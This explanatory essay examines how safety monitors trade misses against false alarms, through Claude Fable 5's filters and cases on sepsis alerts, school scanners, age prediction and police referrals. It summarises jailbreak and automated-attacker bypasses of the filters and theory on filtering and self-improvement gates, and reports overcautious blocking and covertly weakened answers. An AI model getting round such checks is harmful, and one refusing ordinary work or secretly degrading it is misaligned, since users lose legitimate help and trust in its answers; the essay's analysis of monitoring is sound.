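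Closer checks on applicants take longer. Anthropic says reviews for Red Team Access are exceeding the two-week target because of high demand, and it examines every application for Specialized Access in depth with the US government. Anthropic could shorten the wait by hiring more reviewers or asking applicants for less evidence, but asking for less would make it easier for an attacker to get in.

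## Are the errors the detector's fault, or can the requests not be told apart? The case of Claude Fable 5

Checking applicants is slow and intrusive, and it is worth doing only if a request's text leaves out information the monitor needs. Some harmful requests are worded differently from legitimate ones, so a better detector could learn to separate them. But a security consultant and a criminal can type the same question about the same software, and a detector that uses only the question's text has to give both the same score.

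The bell curves of the example monitor overlap, but their shape doesn't reveal why. Suppose that the operator replaces the monitor with a perfect reader, which extracts everything the text contains, and that the million daily exchanges fall into three kinds:

| Text of the exchange | Harmful, per day | Harmless, per day | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful | 60 | 0 | 100% |
| Ambiguous | 40 | 20,000 | 0.2% |
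| Clearly harmless | 0 | 979,900 | 0% |

The perfect reader cannot rank the ambiguous exchanges against each other, so it can only block all of them, none of them or a random share. To catch 95 harmful exchanges, it has to block 35 of the 40 harmful ones in the ambiguous group, along with about 17,500 harmless ones, or 1.75% of harmless traffic. If it stays within the 0.1% limit, it catches only 62 harmful exchanges. The operator's two requirements still conflict, and no improvement in reading the exchanges will change that. The errors that remain even for the best possible reader are called irreducible overlap.

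These errors are irreducible only while the monitor relies on a particular kind of evidence. If 19,100 of the 20,000 harmless senders can prove that they have permission for the work, and no attacker can, the monitor can block everyone else who sends an ambiguous request. It then catches all 100 harmful exchanges and blocks 0.09% of harmless ones. So the operator needs to know which problem they have. If they mistake a poor detector for irreducible overlap, they will make ordinary users prove their identity unnecessarily, and if they make the opposite mistake, they will keep retraining a classifier that can't get any better.

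### Two theorems about the limits of filtering

Two requests can also differ in their text without a filter being able to detect the difference. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some language models there are harmful prompts that no filter can distinguish from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic problems are hard to solve. A related result for filters on responses holds even when the filter has somewhat more computing power than the model. The researchers conclude that external filters can't make an AI system safe without access to the model's internals.

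The assumption about speed is realistic, because a filter as capable as the model would cost about as much to run and would itself need checking. The cryptographic assumption is common but unproven. The assumption about access fits Fable 5 less well, because its cybersecurity filter screens all traffic with a probe that reads the model's internal activity, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The theorem doesn't cover such a probe, so it leaves open whether the probe works.

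The theorem also concerns models that Ball and colleagues designed for the proof. They accept that these models may behave in contrived ways, but point out that some weaknesses in cryptography seemed just as artificial until attackers used them. In 2016, one such weakness cost users of the Ethereum blockchain over $60 million. This is a reasonable warning against overconfidence, but it gives no estimate of how often ordinary models have such prompts.

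Finally, the theorem covers only filters that let innocent prompts through with high probability. It doesn't apply to an operator who drops that requirement, and Anthropic largely dropped it for biology when it launched Fable 5.

The theorem mainly concerns attackers who disguise their requests, not the consultant and the criminal who openly ask the same thing. Ball and colleagues argue that intelligence can't be separated from judgement, which suggests leaving more decisions to the model. But a model can't infer a sender's purpose from text that gives no evidence of it, however good the model's judgement is.

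Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers an AI system that proposes changes to itself and a gate that accepts or rejects each change. Let δ be the share of unsafe changes that the gate accepts at a given step, and a the share of safe changes it accepts. If safe and unsafe changes overlap, any gate that works as a classifier must satisfy:

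a ≤ C × δ^β

Here β is a number between 0 and 1, and C depends on how different the two kinds of change are. Suppose the operator wants the total of the δ values to stay finite over unlimited steps, and so makes δ shrink as 1/n², where n is the step number. With β at 0.75, a can be at most C / n^1.5. These values add up to no more than about 2.6 × C, however many steps the system takes. A limit on total error therefore limits total benefit, and the system eventually stops improving.

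The theorem holds when δ shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p greater than 1. Scrivens notes that some slower schedules also keep the total error finite, and the theorem may not hold for them. For a fixed number of steps, however, every schedule has a ceiling on its benefit. Over a million steps, with a total error budget of 1, a classifier can accept the equivalent of about 87 safe changes, while a gate that accepts only changes it can prove safe could accept about 500,000.

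That contrast depends heavily on the detector's quality. The figure of 87 corresponds to two bell curves whose centres are 1 standard deviation apart. With the example monitor's separation of 3, the same formula gives about 40,000. With a separation of 4.74, which the operator needed to meet the two original requirements, it gives about 495,000. The ceiling still falls further behind as the number of steps grows, but at a million steps a good detector would almost close the gap.

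Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tested 18 classifiers as gates for a neural network that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. All 18 failed to combine finite total error with unlimited benefit. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any classifier whose error rate stays above zero at a fixed setting fails this test over unlimited steps, even if the rate is tiny. The network also had only 240 parameters, and the gates judged changes to those parameters, not requests from people.

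The nearest equivalent for a chatbot would be a demand that the total number of misses stay finite, however long the monitor runs. In the example, 100 harmful exchanges arrive every day, so a million arrive in 10,000 days. To keep the expected number of misses in that time to one, the monitor would have to flag about 96% of harmless traffic. Few operators need such a guarantee. A system that modifies itself might never recover from one bad change, but a company that misses a harmful request can often discover the misuse later, close the account and update its filter. The demand is most reasonable for biological weapons, where a single miss could cause irreversible harm.

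*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) similarly limits its impossibility results for gates on self-improvement to situations where a system's behaviour is unbounded and the gate has to work in every case. The results don't rule out useful gates in restricted settings. So neither theorem can show whether Fable 5's errors were avoidable. To find out, we have to look at what its filters blocked.

### June: a quick launch with a wide margin

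Anthropic launched Fable 5 with filters it knew were too broad, because it wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could. It later estimated that waiting for better biology filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Filters on earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic no longer thought this was enough, because the new model was much better at real scientific work and well-resourced groups might try to misuse it.

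Some of the overlap in biology is real. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. It also mentions captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by studying toxins in snake venom. Skilled attackers can exploit this overlap by describing dangerous work as ordinary research. If most harmful requests look like legitimate research and a miss could be catastrophic, the cost rule favours blocking the whole ambiguous group.

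For cybersecurity, the safety margin meant that Fable 5 answered only requests that looked very clearly safe. Anthropic says the margin also protects against jailbreaks, because many of them unlock only one narrow behaviour. If a jailbreak gets a request slightly past the filter, the request is likely to be one the company blocked only as a precaution.

If a jailbreak lowers the example monitor's score for every harmful exchange by 1, the monitor catches 74% of harmful exchanges at a threshold of 1.36, instead of 95%. To catch 95% despite the jailbreak, the operator has to lower the threshold to about 0.36 in advance, and the monitor then flags 36% of harmless traffic instead of 8.8%.

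The effect of a false positive depends on how someone uses the model. Anthropic explains that its apps automatically send a flagged request to Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model, and tell the user. Through the API, which developers build on, the request fails unless the developer has set up a fallback. An app user therefore gets a somewhat weaker answer, but a failed API request may stop an automated project altogether.

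Fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback, but the rate was far higher for some subjects. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small pseudonymous test from June, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to the model:

| Subject | Questions blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
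| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes, which is no use to anyone building a weapon. This question can be told apart from a dangerous request, so overlap between the two can't explain the block. The filter either couldn't recognise elementary biology or was designed to ignore the difference.

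Benchmark results support the same conclusion. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, scored Fable 5 in two ways. On GPQA Diamond, a standard test of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the filters blocked, and 55.56% when blocked questions counted as failures. If the answers to blocked questions were about as accurate as the rest, the filters blocked around 40% of the test. On Vals AI's overall index, the same change in scoring lowered the result by only 0.22 percentage points.

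The filters also made it harder to know which model people were testing. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, they intervened in about 35% of tasks, and Opus 4.8 sometimes took over halfway through. Only a separate log recorded the switch. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic required permission to keep the questions for 30 days.

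Critics and Anthropic mostly agreed that the filters were too strict. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* quotes Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, as saying the company was being "deliberately more conservative". Critics and Anthropic disagreed about whether an early release was worth the frustration. In Anthropic's defence, biologists whose questions were redirected to Opus 4.8 still had the best model the company had previously offered to everyone, though that helps less when a developer's request fails outright.

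### Hidden limits on AI development

One of Fable 5's original safeguards gave users no notice. It applied to requests about developing frontier AI models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the original system card, which said that the model would keep answering but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness. The company planned to do this by altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model itself.

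Anthropic was worried that Fable 5 would speed up AI development at companies with weaker safeguards. The company's terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but some developers might ignore them. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected its limits on the model's capabilities to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

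That is about 300 requests in a million, far fewer than the filters for biology or cybersecurity blocked, yet the backlash began within hours. Ready, who runs a small travel app and trains some of its AI components, objected that a developer who got a bad answer could no longer tell whether the model had made a mistake, the problem had no solution, or a hidden rule had applied. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Jeremy Howard of the AI group fast.ai objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own research while holding others back.

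On June 10, Anthropic told Goldman that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The system card records a change the next day that would send requests about frontier AI development to an Opus model, with the user's knowledge.

Hidden limits make each false positive more harmful, because a user may rely on an answer that the company has deliberately weakened. They also make false positives almost impossible for outsiders to count. The June exam test worked only because each block produced an error message. If Fable 5 had instead given worse answers to biology questions, its low scores would have seemed to reflect a lack of biology knowledge.

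One argument against visible blocks is that attackers can learn from them when to try something else. Anthropic's own automated attackers did this, going back and trying again each time the filter stopped them. But secrecy also hides a filter's mistakes from legitimate users, and Anthropic already used visible blocks for cybersecurity and biology, where it considered the danger serious enough to restrict the model. It had no obvious reason to treat AI development differently.

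### Export controls and the four categories of cyber use

The government's order of June 12 barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the only setting that met this requirement was to block all users, and the company suspended both models. No classifier could have helped, because a request doesn't contain its sender's nationality.

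The report that led to the order described how to get Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that less capable ones could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the demonstration code. It therefore considered the bypass minor, since the bypass had only reached work inside the safety margin. The company trained the new filter anyway, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

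After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published the four categories of use that its cybersecurity filters were meant to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other available models can't | Block until the company can limit access to trustworthy people |
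| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, analysing logs, studying how malware works | Allow, apart from mistakes |

These categories help separate the two explanations for Fable 5's errors. When the filter blocks someone who is debugging a program, it has usually failed to recognise ordinary work, so a better detector would help. Anthropic deliberately blocks low-risk dual-use requests so that fewer high-risk ones get through, but it could block fewer low-risk requests if the filter told the two apart more reliably.

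High-risk dual use is different because a penetration tester imitates an attacker on purpose, so the work looks much the same whether or not the system's owner has agreed to it. Anthropic writes, "What separates the legitimate case from the harmful one is context", and the relevant context here is who is doing the work and who has authorised it. A legitimate user can describe that context in the request, but an attacker can type the same description. The overlap between legitimate and harmful requests is therefore irreducible for any filter that reads only text, though verified access supplies some of the missing evidence.

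Even the prohibited category contains some legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use techniques for avoiding detection and for moving data out of a network. It still blocks these techniques because it thinks they help attackers much more than defenders.

The same request can also change category while its wording stays the same. Whether finding a vulnerability counts as high-risk depends on whether other available models could find it too. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks uses the example of Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would get the lowest rating, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A filter therefore has to account for what other tools can do as well as what users write.

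A monitor can get some of the missing context without asking anyone for documents. Anthropic began to keep all traffic to these models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. A series of questions about hundreds of unrelated companies reveals much more than a single question about a vulnerability. Keeping the traffic therefore makes persistent attackers easier to tell apart from legitimate users, though everyone loses some privacy.

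### August: a better detector or a moved boundary?

Anthropic attributes August's 85% fall in biology fallbacks to both a better filter and a boundary it moved to allow more requests.

The example monitor shows how differently these two changes can affect misses. Starting from a threshold of 1.36, the operator can cut false positives by 85% in two ways:

| Change | Harmless exchanges flagged | Harmful exchanges caught, of 100 |
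|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 95 |
| Raise the threshold to 2.22 | 1.3% | 78 |
| Move the centres from 3 to 3.87 standard deviations apart, with the threshold at 2.22 | 1.3% | 95 |

Harmless users would notice no difference between the two changes, but raising the threshold alone more than quadruples the misses. Outsiders don't have a miss rate for the August filter, so they can't tell directly which change it resembles more.

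The pattern of blocks gives some indirect evidence. In the June exam test, the filter blocked high-school biology at least as often as virology. If it scored elementary questions as high as virology, raising the threshold could not have released them while keeping professional virology blocked. Yet Anthropic describes roughly this result, with everyday health and school questions now mostly getting through and professional virology still blocked. So the way the filter ranks requests must have changed, not only its threshold.

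This inference depends on the June test, which had only 15 questions per subject. The difference between 15 and 11 blocks could be chance, and exam questions about virology differ from professional requests. But the change in ranking is consistent with the company's decision to rewrite the filter's rules and retrain it. It makes better discrimination likely, though the filter may also miss more.

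The 85% figure also gives a rough upper limit on how much of the original conflict was unavoidable. If the mix of requests stayed the same and the new filter blocked nothing that the old one allowed, then in August Anthropic still blocked at most 15% of the requests that had originally triggered fallbacks, and had decided it could answer the rest. For ordinary users, then, most of the June blocks could have been avoided with a better filter or by accepting slightly more risk. The August update changed much less for professional biologists.

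It isn't entirely clear what the 85% measures. In August, Anthropic applied it to all biology-related fallbacks, but in September it wrote that the filters fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the September description is accurate, the figure doesn't limit what the share of professional requests could be.

Anthropic also made each remaining false positive less harmful. By August, flagged biology requests went to Opus 5, a more capable model than Opus 4.8. Under the cost rule, a better fallback justifies a stricter filter because a wrongly blocked user loses less.

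### Changes since August

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic says that the new version's cybersecurity filters block 60% fewer false positives and, elsewhere, that Claude Code users should see around 60% fewer interventions per session. These are different measures. Part of the improvement came from allowing all users to search for vulnerabilities.

Anthropic restricts this permission to searching source code, the code programmers write. Requests for penetration testing, exploit development and scans of compiled programs still go to an Opus model. Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 was more capable in cybersecurity, so its filters still intervene more readily than those on Opus 5. The margin depends partly on how dangerous it would be to miss a harmful request, so a more capable model can need a stricter filter even as the filter improves.

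Fable 5.1 still blocked research biology, and Fable 5.2, released on November 9, kept strong filters for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic has improved the filters for ordinary users and expanded its verification programmes, which ask professionals in both fields for more evidence. This is what one would expect if the company thinks the remaining conflict is mostly about context.

### What data would settle it

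Anthropic's published miss rates can't be used to answer the question about August, because they all concern cybersecurity and none compares the filters before and after a change.

The closest figure to a general miss rate comes from Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, a miss rate of about 0.7%. But the attempts covered only 41 vulnerabilities, with ten attempts at each, and the model wasn't trying to disguise the task. The filters also took an average of 27 turns to respond.

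SC Media reports a harder test, in which automated attackers had up to 400 turns and could go back whenever the filter blocked them. They succeeded in 5.4% of cases against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Fable 5 was therefore much harder to misuse, but the results don't show how much of the difference came from a better detector and how much from a wider margin. Most of the tasks were also simple.

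Anthropic could settle most of the question by running the June and August biology filters on the same set of expert-labelled requests. The most useful test would be to raise the June filter's threshold until it flags as few harmless requests as the August filter, then compare the share of harmful requests each catches. If the August filter catches more, it is the better detector, but if both catch the same share, Anthropic only moved the boundary between the requests it flags and those it allows.

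The set would usually need only about 60 harmful requests for each filter to distinguish a catch rate of 95% from one of 78%. Distinguishing 99% from 98% would take about 2,300 for each, and a difference that small could matter in biology. Publishing the requests might help attackers, but a government institute could keep them private and release only the rates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has already compared two versions of the cybersecurity safeguards. The set would need regular additions because attackers invent new jailbreaks.

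Measuring irreducible overlap takes a different experiment. Experts would judge each request from its text alone, then again after learning who sent it and what permission they had. If they changed their minds about many requests, the text lacked important information. If they could judge most requests correctly from the text but the filter couldn't, the filter would be at fault.

The verification programmes could also provide data. Anthropic could run Fable's ordinary filter, without blocking anything, on requests from professionals it has already approved for Mythos. Nearly all of these people should be legitimate, so the share of their requests that the filter flags would show how much useful work the public version turns away. That share should fall as the filter gets better at recognising ordinary work. If it levels off well above zero while the filter keeps improving on everyone else's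 requests, probably no filter could avoid the remaining flags from the text alone.

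## Who bears the errors, and who should choose the setting? Hospitals, schools, age checks and police referrals

Experiments like these could show how many of a filter's errors are avoidable, but not who should bear the rest. Misses and false alarms usually harm different people, and whoever sets the threshold may not be harmed by either.

| Monitor | Who sets it | Whom a miss harms | Whom a false alarm harms |
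|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alerts | The hospital | Patients who get treatment late | Staff, and patients who wait while staff check the alert |
| School weapons scanners | The school | Anyone the weapon injures | Students whose bags staff search |
| Age prediction in ChatGPT | OpenAI | Teenagers who get the adult version | Adults who get the teenage version |
| Reports of ChatGPT users to police | OpenAI | Victims of an attack | Users whom police question or detain |

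### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can be fatal. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Hospitals therefore want a monitor that catches most cases early, but staff need alerts that are right often enough to be worth answering.

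Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* summarises an outside evaluation that Andrew Wong and others published in 2021. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases with a precision of 12%, so for every 33 patients it flagged correctly, it flagged about 240 who didn't develop sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

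Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on about 227,000 hospital visits at four US health systems. For each system, they used the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Threshold, out of 100 | Patients with sepsis | False positive rate | Precision | Alerts per case found within 12 hours |
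|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 4.1% | 17% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 6.4% | 12% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 3.5% | 6% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 1.8% | 4% | 20% | 21 |

The 60% figure was a benchmark for the study, and the hospitals may use other thresholds for their real alerts. But the table shows why Epic couldn't choose one good threshold for every hospital. At these settings, a score of 20 would set off an alert only at Michigan. The model also did better at Emory and MetroHealth, probably because more of their patients were already developing sepsis when they arrived, which is easier to predict than sepsis that begins during a long stay.

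The last column looks much worse than the precision column because the model scores every patient every 15 minutes. One patient can therefore set off many alerts, most of them long before sepsis begins or when it never does. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which greatly reduces their number but, as Wong and colleagues point out, doesn't make them more accurate.

People who receive many false alarms tend to respond less to all alarms, including the correct ones. This is called alert fatigue, and an ROC curve doesn't show it, because the curve covers only what the monitor flags. Suppose that one threshold catches 60% of sepsis cases and nurses act promptly on 80% of alerts, so 48% of patients with sepsis benefit. A lower threshold catches 75% of cases, but the extra false alarms reduce the nurses' response rate to 60%, and only 45% of patients benefit. Lowering the threshold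 helps only if:

new response rate / old response rate > old catch rate / new catch rate

The right-hand side is 80% here, so the hospital gains nothing if the response rate falls by a fifth or more. False alarms can then harm the patients the lower threshold was meant to protect. To find out where this happens, a hospital has to measure how its own staff respond.

The 60% benchmark also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour of a visit unless the patient's blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for it before they had a usable score, so the model caught 60% of the other 70%, or about 42% of all cases. The study also counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered tests and antibiotics, so a patient overlooked by both the doctors and the model didn't count as a miss.

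The hospital chooses the threshold and pays for the staff time, while patients bear most of the harm from late treatment and have no say in the choice. Many hospitals could help both themselves and their patients by replacing the first version of the model with the second. At the 60% benchmark, the first version's precision was 7% to 14%, and the second's was 13% to 26%. The second version did better at every threshold in all four systems. According to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version in August 2025, and 95 used the second.

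### Weapons scanners in schools

Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners whose software is supposed to distinguish weapons from ordinary metal objects. Schools want the scanners to catch weapons and ignore laptops, so that students can walk in without emptying their bags. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company of falsely claiming that the scanners did both. By then, more than 800 schools had them. In a court filing quoted by NBC Chicago, the agency said that detection "largely depends on the sensitivity level set by the user", and that higher levels cause more false alarms.

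In October 2022, a scanner at a school reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. Officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. According to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*, this was double the earlier rate.

The 50% is almost certainly a share of the people who walked through, not a share of alarms. If half of all alarms had been false, the other half would have been real weapons, an extraordinary number for a school. At a school with 1,000 students, needless searches would therefore rise from about 250 to 500 each morning. At 30 seconds each, 500 searches would take more than four hours of staff time. If one student was carrying a weapon, at most one alarm in about 500 would be correct.

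The FTC's announcement gives no detection rate for either setting, so it doesn't show how much safety the school gained in return. When Evolv introduced a similar change in 2023, a more sensitive setting meant to find more knives, it warned that the setting would still miss some, set off more false alarms and perhaps require more staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts and set harmless items aside by hand. These steps make the scanner's task easier, but they also remove much of its advantage over a cheaper metal detector.

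KSL reports that the Granite School District in Utah spends $280,000 on a four-year lease for its scanners and $250,000 a year on security staff to run them. Staff account for nearly four-fifths of the annual cost, and a higher sensitivity gives them more work. The district calls the scanners an effective deterrent and says that students have brought fewer weapons since it installed them. The number may have fallen for other reasons, but if the scanners do deter students, they may be worth having even if they miss many knives. Many other customers have also stayed with Evolv. NYU's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* quotes Rachel Greenstadt, an NYU professor, who considers the gains real but sees "a big gap between the promises and the reality".

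Officials at the school where the stabbing happened changed the scanner's setting while everyone was thinking about the weapon it had missed. The injury was terrible and easy to attribute to the scanner, while false alarms caused hundreds of students a few minutes of delay and some embarrassment. Unlike sports fans, the students couldn't avoid the scanner by staying home.

The FTC's settlement with Evolv let some schools cancel their contracts and prohibited the company from misrepresenting its detection rates, false alarm rates or tests. It didn't choose a sensitivity for schools, but the prohibition matters for that choice, because a school that believes a scanner catches every weapon and ignores every laptop doesn't know that it has to choose between detecting more weapons and raising fewer false alarms.

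### Guessing a user's age

OpenAI gives a more restricted version of ChatGPT to people it believes are under 18. In January 2026, it announced in *Our approach to age prediction* that it had begun to estimate users' ages automatically. According to Android Authority, the system uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed and when the user is usually active. If the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI treats the user as under 18 and lets adults prove their age.

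This rule amounts to a low threshold, but "not confident" doesn't specify how low. Suppose an account gets the teenage version if the chance its owner is a minor exceeds 20%. By the cost rule, OpenAI is then treating missing one teenager as equally bad as restricting four adults. At a threshold of 5%, it would be 19 adults.

The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system classified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so if that rate applied to all of them, the system would misclassify about 12 million. It may have improved since. The default applies only when the system is unsure, so it can't help any teenagers who look convincingly like adults.

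There is less evidence about adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in the teenage version and worried about their privacy if they had to verify their age. Each percentage point of error would affect a million people for every 100 million adult users. Complaints can't be used to estimate the error rate, and they give a skewed picture of the errors because adults who lose access have more reason to complain than teenagers who get the adult version.

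OpenAI says it puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers. For adults, its internal phrase is "Treat our adult users like adults", and it acknowledges that asking them for identity documents compromises their privacy. An adult mistaken for a teenager may have to send a selfie to Persona, an outside verification company, to correct the error. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that predictions can change, so someone who has used the adult version for months may suddenly have to verify their age.

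A more accurate detector would reduce the conflict between protecting teenagers and leaving adults alone. But it might need to analyse more of everyone's behaviour, so privacy advocates could oppose the improvement that the other two groups want. Tech Policy Press questions whether safety and privacy are zero-sum in age checks, and they needn't always be. A check that confirms only that someone is over 18 and then deletes the picture intrudes less on an adult's privacy than one that keeps the picture.

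The best threshold also depends on what the two versions of ChatGPT do, and OpenAI keeps changing them. At the end of October, it announced stricter limits on what teenagers can learn about weapons. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*, reports that the limits apply even to questions that appear harmless. An adult hunter mistaken for a teenager now loses more, which is a reason to raise the threshold. OpenAI has also planned an "Adult Mode" with erotic content, which would be a reason to lower the threshold, since a teenager mistaken for an adult could see that content. Its advisory board on wellbeing reportedly opposed the plan unanimously, and the company has postponed the launch indefinitely.

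Changing the threshold can't make the teenage version of ChatGPT itself safe, because a system that guessed every age correctly would still send teenagers to it. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that the group, Common Sense Media, found failures in five areas when it tested that version in October.

### Reporting users to the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios involving gun violence. Van Dort (2026), in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, writes that about a dozen employees then reviewed the posts. The company closed the account but didn't contact the police. In February 2026, the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

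OpenAI's policy at the time required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". That wording comes from *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an account by the law firm Edelson, which also cites the Wall Street Journal for the claim that some of the employees wanted to call the police. If so, trained people applied the same written threshold to the same posts and disagreed. A written standard like this is less exact than a classifier's threshold, because the result depends partly on who reads the case.

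O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister later that month. Reviewers hadn't found "credible and imminent planning" in the account. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, to cover users who might be about to commit violence but hadn't discussed a target, a method and a time. It would have reported the account under the new criteria.

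O'Leary dates this change to "several months" before the letter, so OpenAI had probably relaxed its criteria before the shooting. She doesn't mention any review of accounts closed under the old criteria. A lower threshold helps with such cases only if the operator reassesses them. OpenAI also discovered after the shooting that the perpetrator had a second account, which its system for recognising banned users had missed.

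OpenAI's official wording has hardly changed. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, still refers to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". An outsider who compared this with the earlier wording could hardly tell that the company now needs less evidence to conclude that such a risk exists.

People who want a low threshold can argue that a report to the police works like the first stage of a cascade. OpenAI sees only what someone types, while the police can find out whether that person owns a gun or has threatened anyone. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) describes a Florida case that fits this argument. OpenAI reported a 25-year-old man to the FBI after he wrote that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. Police visited her and learned that he had been harassing her by phone and online. She had screenshots of many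 of the messages. In August, he pleaded guilty to three felonies and received eight years' probation.

The comparison with a cascade is imperfect because a user may never notice that a first classifier wrongly escalated an exchange, but a police investigation can be frightening and harmful even if it ends without charges. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes a Brazilian farmer whom OpenAI reported after he allegedly discussed plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators received only his side of the conversation. The Florida police also received only the user's messages. Without ChatGPT's replies, it is harder to tell whether someone was making a plan, writing fiction or following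 the chatbot's lead.

An invented example shows how quickly false reports can grow. Suppose that reviewers examine 10,000 accounts and that ten of the owners would go on to attack somebody:

| Threshold for a report | Future attackers reported | Other people reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| Low | 8 | 300 | 3% |

The lower threshold identifies three more attackers and sends the police to 250 more people who wouldn't have attacked anyone, or about 83 for each additional attacker. Many people would accept that if the police made a short visit and offered help, but far fewer would if each of the 250 spent 54 days in custody. The right threshold therefore depends on what the local police do with a report, and OpenAI sends reports to countries whose police behave very differently.

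Privacy advocates can also object that reporting changes what people write. If users believe that OpenAI may report them to the police, some will stop telling ChatGPT about their violent thoughts. OpenAI would then lose evidence about the dangerous users, and the others would lose a chance to calm down or be directed to help. It is hard to know how often this happens, but like alert fatigue, it may make a lower threshold prevent less harm than a test on old conversations suggests.

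OpenAI made over 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and says they are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo notes that the company published no figure for earlier quarters and didn't say how many reports led to arrests or charges. Even complete records would leave some doubt, because if the police stop someone who would have killed, no attack follows, and the case can look the same as a false alarm.

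### Who should choose?

The setting is easiest to choose when the same person bears both kinds of error. An adult who wants a filter on what they read can decide how strict it should be, just as a patient can choose the risk at which to have a biopsy. OpenAI's planned "trusted contact" feature would let adults name someone for the company to notify when the user may need support. But letting users choose the setting doesn't protect other people. Someone planning an attack would choose never to be reported, and a student carrying a knife would switch the scanner off. A hospital patient who asked for very sensitive alerts would take nurses' attention away from other patients on the ward.

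The provider, meaning the company that makes or runs the monitor, usually has the most information. OpenAI can compare cases from many countries, notice new patterns and improve the detector instead of merely moving the threshold. However, it feels only part of the harm that its errors cause. The ratio it acts on may therefore be:

true cost ratio × (share of harm from misses it feels / share of harm from false alarms it feels)

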